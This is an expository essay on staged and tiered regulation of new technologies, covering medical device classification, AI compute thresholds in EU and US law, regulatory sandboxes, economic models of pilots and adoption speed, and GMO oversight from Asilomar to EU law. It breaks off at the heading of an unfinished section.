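### What puts a product in a tier

Medical device laws classify devices mainly by intended use. In the United States, a tongue depressor is in class I, a powered wheelchair in class II and a pacemaker in class III. The EU AI Act does the same for high-risk systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act*, a briefing on draft guidelines that the European Commission published in 2026, explains that the provider's intended purpose determines how a system is classified, even if no one has used it that way yet. Officials would assess linked systems as a whole, so a provider could not avoid high-risk classification by splitting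 one product into several. But the provider largely declares the intended purpose, and a general-purpose model that can rank job applicants also has many low-risk uses.

European drone rules sort flights into three categories by operating conditions. In the "open" category, a pilot needs no permission to fly a drone that weighs less than 25 kilograms, stays in sight and below 120 metres, keeps away from crowds and drops nothing. An operator who wants to exceed those limits, as a parcel company would, enters the "specific" category and usually has to assess the risks and obtain an authorisation. Drones that carry passengers are in the "certified" category, whose rules resemble those for ordinary aircraft.

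This method works better than the others for poorly known hazards, because officials can keep a drone away from crowds without knowing why it might fall. It works less well for products that are hard to confine, such as an AI model that anyone can download.

Legislators have set thresholds for overseeing the most capable AI models based on the amount of computation used to train them and, in the United States, the size of the developer as well. Developers above the threshold must, for example, publish a safety plan and report serious incidents.

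| Law or bill | Operations used in training | Size of developer |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ | No test |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | "Large" if revenue exceeded $500 million in the previous year |
| New York's RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | "Large" above $500 million a year |
| FRONTIER Act (bill in Congress) | More than 10²⁶ | "Large" with revenue over $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending in three years; "very large" with over $5 billion and at least $10 billion |

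Illinois has adopted nearly the same definitions as California and New York, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. The federal figures come from the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), introduced in July, and could change. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) relays a report that one of the bill's two lead sponsors is rewriting it and may go ahead without the other.

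Revenue is a rough guide to whether a company can afford the duties. That matters under the courts' test, because paperwork that is a minor expense for a very large company could put a small laboratory out of business. But revenue does not measure danger. A start-up could raise $5 billion from investors, train a model as capable as any in the world and sell nothing. Under SB 53 it would have only the lighter duties that apply to every developer above the computing threshold. Under the FRONTIER Act it would not count as large, whatever it spent, until its revenue passed $50 million.

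New York's legislature first set a threshold of $100 million a year in spending on computation, which would have covered such a company. The state later replaced this with California's revenue test, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* describes. California's revenue threshold had been $100 million until legislators raised it to meet opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

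### Clearance by resemblance

Every tier uses a proxy for the hazard, such as tonnage in the European chemicals law. American medical device law often uses resemblance to an existing device. Under section 510(k), the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) clears a new device if it is "substantially equivalent" to a "predicate", a device already legally on sale. *Substantial Equivalence Premarket Review* (Shapiro 2014) defends this as the right approach for most devices. By its figures, about 98 per cent of the devices that need review before sale take this route, and about 2 per cent go through full approval or a variant of it.

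Resemblance to an earlier device is a sensible guide when the earlier device is known to be safe and the differences don't matter. Some artificial hips met neither condition. In most artificial hips, a metal or ceramic ball turns in a plastic socket, and the plastic wears out. Manufacturers hoped that a metal socket would last longer. But in some patients, the two metal surfaces shed particles of cobalt and chromium that damaged the surrounding tissue.

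The FDA had put metal-on-metal hips in class III, its highest tier. But the law firm Hogan Lovells explains that, even in class III, new devices could be cleared by comparison with a type sold before May 1976 until the FDA called for full applications for that type. The FDA had not done so for metal-on-metal hips, so they received the lighter review despite being correctly classified, and UCSF (2013) reports that they reached patients without clinical trials.

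In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant*, Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg (2013) traced the predicates of the ASR, an implant made by Johnson & Johnson's subsidiary DePuy, then the predicates of those predicates, and found 95 devices. They point out that many devices used as predicates have never been assessed for safety and effectiveness, and that surgeons have abandoned some of them because they performed badly.

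Small differences between each device and its predicate can add up over a chain of devices. If each new device keeps 95 per cent of its predecessor's design, the twentieth successor keeps only about 36 per cent of the original (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A manufacturer can also combine features from two predicates, even if nobody has tried those features together.

DePuy recalled the ASR hip implant in August 2010, after surgeons had implanted about 93,000 worldwide. British data showed that roughly one patient in eight had needed a repeat operation within five years. A trial of 400 patients would have revealed this, with about 50 repeat operations compared with 20 at a rate of 5 per cent. But the trial would have taken five years, and patients would have waited that long for the hip if it had been a good one.

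Supporters of 510(k) can fairly reply that one bad family of implants does not discredit a route that nearly all reviewed devices take, and that the FDA would need far more staff to put them all through full approval. But the case is a reason to check how a predicate has performed before accepting it. It also shows that resemblance to a predicate is least useful for predicting harms that depend on small differences, such as how two surfaces wear inside the body.

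### Counting computation

AI legislators chose a number instead of a comparison. An operation is a single sum, such as adding or multiplying two numbers, and developers can estimate the total before they start training. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, give the usual formula:

- Operations ≈ 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) that are active at a time, and D is the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it trains on.
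- The 6 is made up of about two operations per parameter to process each token and four to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards.
- Meta's Llama 3.1 had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

Llama 3.1 is therefore above the European line and below the American one. A more detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10²⁵, so the short formula is good enough for most purposes. Outsiders can also make a rough check, without seeing the model, from how many chips a developer used and for how long.

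Computation is only an indirect measure of risk, though, because it stands in for capability, which in turn stands in for risk. Erben and colleagues report that computation predicts a model's average performance across many tasks but is unreliable for any single task. Regulators often worry about a single task, such as helping someone make a weapon.

The link between training computation and capability is also weakening. Developers now improve finished models with further training that needs comparatively little computation, or let them work longer on each answer, which adds nothing to the training total. Better methods also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability. If they halved it every year, an ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today would take about 6 × 10²⁴ in four years, below both thresholds. Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a different kind of example. Models from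 the Chinese company DeepSeek were below California's threshold, yet in American government tests they were far easier to hijack than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Greater efficiency is a reason to lower the threshold, but Erben and colleagues recommend raising the European one to 10²⁶. They think it should pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for close study, because a regulator can evaluate only a limited number. Their forecasts of how many models would pass 10²⁵ by various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007. They also argue that an ability may become less alarming as society builds defences against it. That is plausible for fake photographs, which people can learn to distrust, but much less so for weapons against which no good defence exists. For those weapons, older, cheaper models would still matter after they had dropped out of the top 20.

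The threshold has not moved so far. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted it raised to spare local firms. In April 2026 the Commission had still not committed itself, although Bertuzzi (2026) wrote in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were about to cross the threshold. The EU amended the Act in July, and National Law Review still gives the threshold as 10²⁵.

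### Correcting a wrong tier

If any stand-in for risk will sometimes put a product in the wrong tier, the law needs a way to move it. One remedy is a cautious default. In American device law, a new device with no predicate (a comparable device already legally on the market) automatically goes into class III, the strictest tier, however harmless it looks. Since 1997, its maker has been able to ask the FDA to move it down, so the burden of proof falls on the company that wants lighter treatment. But a stricter default also gives companies more to gain by claiming, through the 510(k) process, that their products are substantially equivalent to existing ones.

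Reclassification can also follow evidence of harm. In 2016, six years after DePuy's recall, the FDA required full approval for metal-on-metal total hip replacements. A regulator could act sooner by setting a trigger in advance, such as a repeat-operation rate above which a device is automatically suspended from use as a predicate.

Powers to adjust thresholds need to work in both directions. Under *Article 51* of the EU AI Act, the Commission must amend the computing threshold when technical progress requires it. It can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or impact. In California, legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust who counts as a developer under SB 53. The state's technology department will instead advise on the definitions every year from 2027. Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would have to consider efficiency gains when they review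 the thresholds, but could only raise them. If a dangerous ability became cheap to train, they would need Congress to lower the thresholds.

A third remedy is to base the tier on what a model can do. Regulators might test whether it can break into a protected network unaided, for example, and set the developer's duties by the result. This removes one of the two steps between computation and risk. However, nobody can test a model before it exists, and testers may miss an ability that users later bring out with better tools. Computation is more useful as a first filter. Regulators could use it to decide which developers must notify them before training, then use tests to set the tier afterwards. Erben and colleagues suggest investigating any model that performs unusually well for its declared computation, in order to catch false declarations. This would also identify models that had become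 capable through more efficient methods.

A model's capability doesn't show how many people are exposed to it. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk*, another study for the Commission's research centre, proposes a way to measure how widely people use a model. A mediocre model biased against certain surnames might do little damage in one office but a great deal if thousands of employers relied on it.

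### Regulatory sandboxes

When nobody knows which tier a product belongs in, a regulator can let the company test it on a few customers under supervision and relaxed rules, an arrangement called a regulatory sandbox. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority announced the first in 2015, for financial technology companies, and more than 50 countries have followed.

The British scheme gives each company a case officer and permission to sell to a limited number of customers. After six months the company submits a report and leaves, often to apply for full authorisation. Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues (2020), in *Inside the regulatory sandbox*, studied what happened to the 118 companies that entered in five groups between November 2016 and April 2019.

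The authority picks companies it considers innovative, so they might have attracted investors anyway. Cornelli and colleagues therefore compared companies that had already entered with others that the authority admitted later. Over the next two years, the earlier entrants raised about 15 per cent more capital, or roughly $700,000 each, and their probability of raising any capital increased by 50 per cent. The researchers got almost the same result when they compared entrants with companies that never took part, matched by age, industry, location and the sex of the chief executive.

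The gain was larger for small, young companies, and much of the new money came from foreign and first-time investors, who would have known least about them. Companies whose chief executives had a background in financial law gained less, presumably because they needed a case officer less. The published version, Cornelli and colleagues' *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (2024), also reports that companies that entered a sandbox were more likely to survive and took out more patents.

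This is good evidence that the sandbox helped companies raise money, but not that it made their products safer. Cornelli and colleagues measured funding and judged it too early to assess the effects on consumers or financial stability. The extra money came mostly in the first two quarters after entry, when many of the trials were unfinished. Investors seem to have taken admission itself as a mark of quality, so a company may grow, and become harder to refuse, before its trial has produced any results. To find out whether sandboxes catch dangerous products, researchers would have to compare customers' losses and complaints at companies that went through one with those at similar companies that did not.

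## Why proceed in stages

A sandbox or other pilot is worth running only if it is likely enough to reveal a serious fault, and simple arithmetic gives the minimum probability.

### A worked example

Suppose a new technology is good with probability 0.8 and bad with probability 0.2. At full scale, a good technology is worth +100 to society and a bad one −600. A regulator who must choose at once between full release and a ban compares two figures:

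- Full release: 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 = 80 − 120 = −40
- Ban: 0

The ban wins, even though the technology is probably good.

Now suppose the regulator can first allow a pilot at 5 per cent of full scale. The pilot has an expected net loss of 2, which is 5 per cent of the expected loss of 40 at full scale. If the pilot always reveals a bad technology, the regulator expands only good ones. Expansion then has an expected benefit of 0.8 × 100 = 80, which leaves 78 after subtracting the pilot's loss. A bad technology still does harm worth 30 during the pilot, and that harm falls on the people who took part.

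Real pilots miss things. Let d be the probability that the pilot exposes a bad technology, and assume that it never raises a false alarm about a good one. The regulator expands whenever the pilot is clean:

- Gain from good technologies: 0.8 × 100 = 80
- Loss from bad ones that slip through: 0.2 × (1 − d) × 600 = 120(1 − d)
- Value of expanding: 80 − 120(1 − d) = 120d − 40, which is positive only if d is above 1/3
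- Total after subtracting the cost of the pilot: 120d − 42

| Chance that the pilot exposes a bad technology | Best decision after a clean pilot | Total value |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | Expand | 78 |
| 75% | Expand | 48 |
| 50% | Expand | 18 |
| 25% | Stop | −2 |

One bad technology cancels out the benefits of six good ones, so expanding use is worthwhile only if the chance that a technology is bad is below 1 in 7. That chance starts at 1 in 5. A pilot that finds no harm lowers it enough only if d, the pilot's chance of detecting a bad technology, is above 1/3. The pilot is worth running only if d is above 0.35, because its benefits must also outweigh its cost.

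The odds in this example are invented, and nobody knows the real odds for a poorly characterised hazard. This uncertainty hardly matters with a perfect pilot, which is better than a ban unless the chance of a bad technology is above 78 per cent. But if the pilot detects only half of bad technologies, the threshold drops to 24 per cent. A regulator who doesn't know the odds therefore has good reason to spend money on making the pilot better at detecting bad technologies.

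The example also ignores delay. If waiting for the results reduced the value of a good technology from 100 to 95, the total with a perfect pilot would fall from 78 to 74.

### The value of keeping options open

In this example, a regulator who must decide immediately can expect at most 0. One who could first find out for free whether the technology was good would expect 80. Economists call the difference "option value" or "quasi-option value". The idea goes back to two separate papers from 1974, Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* and one by the economist Claude Henry.

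The standard case is a piece of land that its owner can either preserve or irreversibly develop. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) reduces the argument to two periods. An owner who preserves the land now and learns its true value before the second period can then pick the better use, while an owner who fixes the plan today has to pick the use that looks better on average. Choosing with more knowledge can't be worse on average than choosing with less, so option value is never negative.

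Option value may still be too small to change the decision. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that immediate development can be right despite being irreversible, if the early benefits are large enough. OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a manual on cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value justified some extra conservation, but valuing the forests correctly mattered much more.

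Keeping an option open is also worthless if nobody will learn anything in the meantime. Refusing a technology can also have irreversible effects. The OECD chapter makes this point about climate change: money spent on cutting emissions cannot be recovered if warming proves mild, but severe warming cannot be undone. Similarly, patients can die while regulators wait for evidence on a good medicine.

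The original proofs dealt with all-or-nothing choices or linear benefits. Later economists found cases in which the prospect of learning more did not justify holding back. In *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) re-examined these cases and concluded that the real exceptions are rather special.

A more practical difficulty is that economists' advice on how fast to release a technology depends heavily on how they assume people will learn about it. Fisher and Hanemann contrast drilling for oil off California with clearing a forest. Only exploratory wells can show whether there is oil worth extracting, which is a reason to drill a few. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of forest plants without anyone felling a tree. Economists now call the first kind of discovery learning by doing and the second learning by waiting.

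### Learning by waiting

Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy of many sectors, each of which can switch to a new technology that improves faster than the old one. The new technology may turn out to have disastrous uses. If it does, some sectors will be unable to switch back, and the damage will be greater the more capable the technology has become. Society learns about this risk only as time passes, because each year without a disaster lowers the estimated chance of a future one, however many sectors have switched.

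Under these assumptions, gradual adoption is best. The sectors with the least potential for harm adopt the new technology first, and adoption speeds up once people are fairly sure that no disaster is coming. In one illustration, the chance of a disaster starts at 20 per cent, a disaster would take 20 years to arrive on average, and half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. After 20 years without a disaster, the chance that one is still to come has fallen only to about 8 per cent. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent for the old one.

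If it grows by 3.8 per cent, full adoption takes almost 60 years. In the model, a more capable technology is adopted more slowly, even though its benefits are greater, because it also does more damage when it goes wrong. When most of the benefits lie far in the future, a few years' delay also sacrifices relatively little.

The timescales are only as reliable as the numbers used to calculate them. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20 per cent figure by doubling the median answer in a survey of AI experts about existential risk, and they acknowledge huge uncertainty about all such figures. Their more robust result is that companies adopt the technology too fast because they bear only part of the damage. A government could improve on this by barring the most dangerous sectors from using the technology until a set date.

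### Learning by doing

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes the opposite, that harm is discovered only through use. If a technology is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first of the model's two periods equals the share of full scale that the technology has reached. A 5 per cent pilot would therefore reveal the harm only 5 per cent of the time, far below the one-third that the worked example requires.

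Suppose each period has the payoffs of the worked example and counts equally. The regulator releases a share x of the technology in the first period, then expands fully if no harm appears:

- First period: −40x
- Second period: 80 − 120(1 − x)
- Total: 80x − 40

Any first step smaller than half of full scale loses money on average. The best choice is to release everything at once, which costs 40 on average in the first period but reveals for certain whether the technology is bad. If it is, the regulator withdraws it. If not, it stays, and the average gain in the second period is 80.

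That works only if the regulator can withdraw the technology. If use can never shrink, a ban is the better choice on the same numbers. If the chance of a bad technology were instead only 10 per cent, the regulator would do best to begin at three-quarters of full scale and expand later, even though full release would look worthwhile from the start. Gans finds more generally that learning by doing favours faster adoption when adoption is reversible, and makes an optimistic regulator more careful when it is not.

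In the worked example, Gans's assumption about how much a small pilot can reveal is too pessimistic for harms that affect users independently. If a product is meant for a million people, a 5 per cent pilot includes 50,000 of them. A harm that affects 1 user in 10,000 would then appear at least once with a probability of over 99 per cent, and even 4,100 users would be enough to bring that probability above the one-third threshold. But if a harm is so rare that full-scale use would cause about one case, the chance that it appears in the pilot is indeed about 5 per cent.

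### When the company learns more than the regulator

In both of these models, the regulator sees all the evidence. In practice, the company often sees it first and has less reason to worry about harm. Suppose a company would gain 100 from a good technology but lose only 200 from a bad one, because other people bear the rest of the harm. It will want to continue as long as the chance that the technology is bad is below 1 in 3, whereas the public would want to stop once that chance reaches 1 in 7.

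Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this "weak optimism" in *Robust Technology Regulation*. They look for a rule that protects the public however the company learns, because the regulator may not know what the company could discover or how quickly. They find that the regulator can charge a fixed fee at the start, let the company experiment without further charges up to a fixed limit, and then forbid it to go further.

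Leaving the company free to choose its pace below the limit lets it respond to bad news. Because the company is more eager to proceed than the public, any news bad enough to make it stop would also make the public want to stop. The limit also restrains a company that is only weakly optimistic, which a tax on each step might not do. A company that sees no accidents can become just confident enough to keep paying the tax, and the eventual harm has no upper bound. If the regulator learns too, it should move the limit, but only in response to its own evidence, not the company's enthusiasm.

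*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this to companies that learn both by using a technology and by waiting, and assumes that nobody can reverse an expansion. Under an adaptive speed limit, the regulator caps how far the technology may spread by each date and raises the cap faster or slower as evidence comes in.

According to their first theorem, the regulator should set the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and had only its own information. This gives the best guaranteed result, whatever else the company learns and however much keener it is on the technology than the public is. If a company stays below the cap, it has learned something that makes caution worthwhile, and the public benefits from that caution too.

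A regulator may adopt a rule that looks sensible at the outset, then be tempted to rewrite it once the technology has spread, and a company that expects this will act accordingly. In their second theorem, Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that when the technology can grow only in a finite number of steps, the adaptive speed limit is the only rule that gives the best guarantee and that the regulator would never have reason to replace.

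These results are strong, but they apply only to a single company. A company racing a rival might ignore bad news because stopping would give the rival the market, and it would then always run at the cap. The theorems also depend on the regulator being able to enforce the cap. They do not determine how high it should be in any real case, which Koh and Sanguanmoo leave to democratic debate.

### Approval, withdrawal and liability

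Besides approving products before sale, a regulator can make companies pay for harm or order a product off the market. *Regulation with Experimentation* (Henry, Loseto and Ottaviani, 2018) studies how to combine these powers. In its model, a company first tests a product at its own expense. If the product goes on sale, evidence continues to arrive, perhaps at a different speed. The company earns the same from a good product as from a bad one, so without regulation it would launch immediately and never withdraw.

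A planner acting for society would abandon testing if confidence in the product fell too low, launch the product if confidence rose high enough, and withdraw it if confidence later dropped below a level between those two thresholds. A product needs stronger evidence to enter the market than to stay there because, after launch, every further day of learning puts the public at risk but also brings benefits if the product is good.

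The company pays for the tests, so the regulator also has to consider whether the company will run them. If the company captures most of the benefit of a good product, it tends to keep testing for too long. The regulator should then set the thresholds for approval and withdrawal where the planner would, and use liability to discourage weak projects. If most of the benefit goes to other people, as with a vaccine that ends an epidemic, the company has too little reason to keep testing. The regulator should then drop liability and be more lenient about approval and withdrawal.

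Henry and colleagues see roughly this pattern in practice. Liability is the main safeguard for ordinary consumer products, approval is the main safeguard for medicines, and aircraft fall in between. Their examples fit the pattern only loosely, though. They describe approval as lenient wherever regulators use it, yet a new drug takes an average of 12 years to get from pre-clinical testing to American approval. Their example of quick certification backed by liability is the Boeing 737 MAX, for which most of the payments came after two crashes.

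### What staging assumes

The case for proceeding in stages depends on four assumptions:

- The harm shows at small scale.
- It shows before the regulator has to decide on the next stage.
- The regulator can stop the expansion. This may fail for living organisms that spread by themselves.
- Somebody is willing to stop it, even after the company has acquired customers and employees who would lose out.

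In the worked example, detecting a bad technology helps only if the regulator stops it, so the probability of detection is multiplied by the probability that the regulator acts. Suppose the pilot exposes 80 per cent of bad technologies. If the regulator always acts on the result, the total value is 120 × 0.8 − 42 = 54. If it acts only half the time, it stops 40 per cent of bad technologies, and the total falls to 120 × 0.4 − 42 = 6. A ban would be the better choice if the pilot exposed slightly fewer bad technologies or the regulator acted slightly less often.

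### Harms that take decades

Diethylstilbestrol, or DES, is a synthetic oestrogen that doctors began giving to pregnant women in the 1940s to prevent miscarriage. In 1953 William Dieckmann and colleagues in Chicago published a controlled trial of about 1,600 women, which showed that DES did not prevent miscarriage. The trial did not detect the drug's worst effect, which was cancer in daughters exposed in the womb. In 1971 Arthur Herbst and colleagues in Boston reported eight young women with a very rare vaginal cancer. The mothers of seven of them had taken DES while pregnant. Later studies put the risk of this cancer at about 1 in 1,000 for exposed daughters.

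Even a much longer trial would probably have missed the cancer risk to daughters of women who took DES. About half of the women in the Chicago trial took the drug, so they would have had roughly 400 daughters. If doctors had followed all of them into adulthood, they would have had only about a one-in-three chance of seeing even one cancer. Many more women were taking DES outside the trial, but in 1953 their daughters were still small children.

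In Koh and Sanguanmoo's model of speed limits, a regulator may have seen a technology used widely for a short time and narrowly for a long time, and still not know what wide use will do over a long time. A harm that is both rare and slow to appear can go unnoticed in both cases.

Staged oversight could have reduced the harm from asbestos, even though no pilot of reasonable length would have revealed that it causes mesothelioma. This cancer typically appears 30 to 40 years after a person first breathes in the fibres. British imports of asbestos peaked in the 1960s and 1970s, but deaths from mesothelioma kept rising for decades and reached about 2,500 a year in the 2010s. But asbestos dust also scars the lungs, which takes less time, and the factory inspector Lucy Deane warned of the dust's effects in 1898, long before use peaked. If a regulator had been required to decide in the following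 years whether use could expand, it could have refused because of the lung damage alone, and so prevented many cancers that nobody yet knew about.

There was no such early warning that DES caused cancer. The trial did show that the drug did not work, and an ineffective drug is not worth even a small unknown risk. That was reason enough to stop prescribing DES, but many doctors continued.

If a harm takes 20 years to appear, a three-year pilot cannot detect it, and d is zero. The regulator may mistake the clean result for evidence of safety. In the worked example, a regulator who believes that d is 90 per cent expects a total value of 66 from running the pilot and expanding if it is clean. If d is really zero, the true figure is −42, which is worse than releasing the technology without a pilot.

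Waiting 20 years before every expansion would reveal harms that take that long to appear, but few patients would accept the delay for a useful medicine. A faster alternative is to track the earliest users and their children for decades while others begin to use the product. If it causes disease, the first users will fall ill before most of the later ones, and the regulator can at least stop new people from starting. Researchers can also look for early changes in the body that tend to precede disease, if they know which disease to expect.

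### Harms that appear only at mass use

Some harms depend on how many people use a technology at once. One farmer who adds antibiotics to feed makes little difference to bacteria elsewhere, but thousands doing so can make a drug useless in hospitals. Gans gives the example of a social media algorithm that seems harmless in a short test but changes people's behaviour once it is widespread. Laboratory tests and small pilots can show how a product affects its users, but not how everyone else will adapt to it.

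A small pilot is less informative when harm grows faster than use. Suppose harm grows with the square of use, so that doubling the number of users quadruples the harm. If a bad technology does harm worth 600 at full scale, a pilot at 5 per cent of that scale does harm worth 600 × 0.05² = 1.5, compared with 30 if harm were proportional to use. The pilot does less damage, but the signal the regulator is looking for is 20 times weaker and could easily be lost in ordinary variation.

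To study local effects, the regulator can concentrate the pilot in one place. Flying a thousand delivery drones over one town, rather than scattering them across a country, might show how often they get in each other's way, how much noise residents will put up with and what happens when a storm forces them all to land. The town bears more of the risk this way, so its residents have a stronger claim to be asked first.

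A local trial cannot reveal effects that build up across the whole world. In a pilot limited to one country, CFCs would have seemed as harmless as their manufacturers believed, because damage to the ozone layer depends on the total amount released worldwide. The research behind the chemists' 1974 warning did not require anyone to use more CFCs, but it began only after the gases had been on sale for more than 40 years.

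## Genetically modified organisms: from sealed laboratory to open release

Biologists learned in the early 1970s to splice DNA from one species into another, and they kept the resulting genetically modified organisms (GMOs) inside laboratories for years before anyone planted them in a field. Containment became the first stage of GMO oversight, and governments later added stages for field trials and commercial sale.

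### The pause and the Asilomar conference

Researchers usually put the spliced DNA, called recombinant DNA, into *E. coli* bacteria, which copied it as they multiplied. Some strains of *E. coli* live in the human gut and swap genes with bacteria that cause disease. In the open letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, some of which cause cancer, to DNA that could multiply in bacteria. They conceded that the risk was "potential rather than demonstrated". According to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, every laboratory observed the pause.

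In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, to decide whether to end a voluntary pause on some recombinant DNA experiments. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1975) reported in *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* that most of the work could resume if containment matched the estimated risk. They expected the estimates to be "difficult and intuitive at first", so protection would be strictest at the beginning and change as knowledge grew. Some experiments remained off limits, including any with DNA from highly dangerous germs.

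The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which paid for most of this research, issued guidelines in 1976 that set four levels of physical containment. P1 meant the ordinary practice of a hospital laboratory, while at P4 scientists worked through glove ports in airtight cabinets. Three levels of biological containment, EK1 to EK3, relied on bacteria that survive poorly outside the laboratory. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain, K-12. EK2 required a weakened version, and only about one bacterium in 100 million would survive an escape. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about ten would survive a spill of that size, which is a good reason to use both kinds of containment.

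An advisory committee decided which levels each type of experiment needed. Donald Fredrickson, the NIH director at the time, described this as "scaling conjectural hazards by parliamentary procedure" (*A History of the Recombinant DNA Guidelines in the United States*). The guidelines also ruled out deliberately releasing the organisms into the environment.

### Why the rules loosened

In June 1977 specialists met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, and agreed that K-12 was harmless and that inserting foreign DNA could not make it cause disease. They reasoned that K-12 could not settle in the gut and that modified bacteria tended to lose out to their unmodified relatives. The record of safe use was weaker evidence. Within about four years of the 1974 letter, researchers had carried out more than 250 studies with no sign of harm, but by the rule of three, that only rules out harm in more than about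 1 study in 80.

Fredrickson admits that the molecular biologists who wrote the rules should have consulted experts on infection, who already knew how unlikely K-12 was to cause an epidemic. If they had, the rules could perhaps have started out milder.

Johnson (1982), in *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines*, a briefing for Congress, lists the main steps by which the NIH relaxed its rules:

| Date | Change |
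|---|---|
| December 1978 | Lower containment for most experiments, none required for the least hazardous, and a procedure for future changes |
| January 1980 | Lower containment for many experiments with K-12, the strain in about 80 per cent of studies |
| July 1981 | Most work with K-12 exempt |
| April 1982 | Simpler rules, still compulsory for institutions with NIH funding |

The first revision of the NIH's 1976 guidelines took two and a half years, although Fredrickson thought the need for it was clear within six months. The guidelines contained no procedure for changing them, and the NIH had to get through public hearings, an environmental impact statement and two lawsuits. Talbot writes in *Development of the National Institutes of Health Guidelines for Recombinant DNA Research* that after the 1978 revision supplied a procedure, the NIH amended the rules about every three months. Talbot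 adds that by 1983 thousands of laboratories had made millions of recombinant clones without any demonstrated hazard.

The evidence justified looser rules, and commercial interest added to the pressure for them. Companies expected to make money from the technique, which was already being used to produce human insulin in bacteria. Even so, after two prominent biologists proposed making the guidelines voluntary, the committee voted 17 to 3 in 1982 to keep them compulsory.

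### What the scientists left out

Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists at Asilomar were making public policy "in private". Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha develop this criticism in *CRISPR Democracy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. The organisers excluded ethics and biological weapons from the agenda, and nobody came from the developing world. The participants discussed how to stop organisms escaping, which they knew how to do, but did not consider what would happen if somebody released them on purpose. Jasanoff and colleagues see the later fights over modified crops, in which protesters destroyed trial plots and consumers organised boycotts, as the public reopening questions that the scientists had closed at Asilomar.

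The 1975 meeting's agenda was narrow, though Berg and colleagues warned that large-scale use in agriculture might cause serious problems and asked for research before anyone tried it. A meeting about laboratory safety could reasonably leave farming for later. It is hard to know whether a broader discussion would have prevented a dispute over genetically modified crops, which did not yet exist.

Members of the public proved able to judge whether laboratory work should go ahead. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, called for a halt to P3 and P4 recombinant DNA work at Harvard and MIT while a board of residents studied it. The board's members, who included a nurse, a social worker and a former mayor with a heating-oil business, knew nothing about the subject beforehand. After more than 75 hours of testimony, they recommended letting the research proceed under the NIH guidelines,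 with a few extra restrictions.

Other critics think there was too much caution. Rice Magazine's *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*, an account of a 2025 anniversary summit, mentions the view that the conference disrupted research for no good reason. That is easier to say now than in 1974, but consulting infection specialists earlier might have shortened the disruption.

### Europe's three steps

The European Union's *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001) makes staging an explicit principle for GMOs. Developers may reduce containment and increase the scale of release only gradually, and only if an evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one is safe. A separate law covers work with GMOs in containment.

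| Step | Where the organism is | What the developer must show first |
|---|---|---|
| Contained use | Laboratory, greenhouse or similar facility | The containment suits the organism's likely hazards |
| Field trial | Outdoors, for research | An environmental risk assessment supports this release in this place |
| Sale | Anywhere the consent allows | Field tests in ecosystems that its use could affect were satisfactory, and there is a plan to monitor it |

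Officials assess each organism case by case, because the same change can matter in one plant and not in another. Oilseed rape, for example, has several wild relatives in Europe that could pick up a gene from it, while maize has almost none. The assessment must cover delayed and cumulative effects as well as immediate ones. Once sales begin, the developer must also monitor for unforeseen effects. The first consent lasts at most ten years, and officials can revise all its conditions when the developer applies to renew it.

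Renewal therefore requires officials to make a decision even if nobody has reported a problem. Applied Microbiology International, a scientific society, describes a proposal to allow consents for modified microorganisms with no expiry date. That would reduce paperwork, but officials would no longer have a fixed date for reviewing the monitoring results.

The first step may also teach less than the principle implies. For *Responsible Learning About Risks Arising from Emerging Biotechnologies*, Bouchaut and Asveld (2021) interviewed nine people involved in Dutch permits for contained work. If an experiment involves something new whose risks are unclear, the permit office may forbid it, demand stricter containment or ask the researchers to change it to fit existing norms. Researchers are responsible for preventing known risks, but not for investigating uncertain ones. Nine interviews in one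 country are thin evidence, but researchers clearly have an incentive to redesign an experiment to avoid an unknown risk rather than propose to study it, because they get a permit sooner.

### Two opposite complaints

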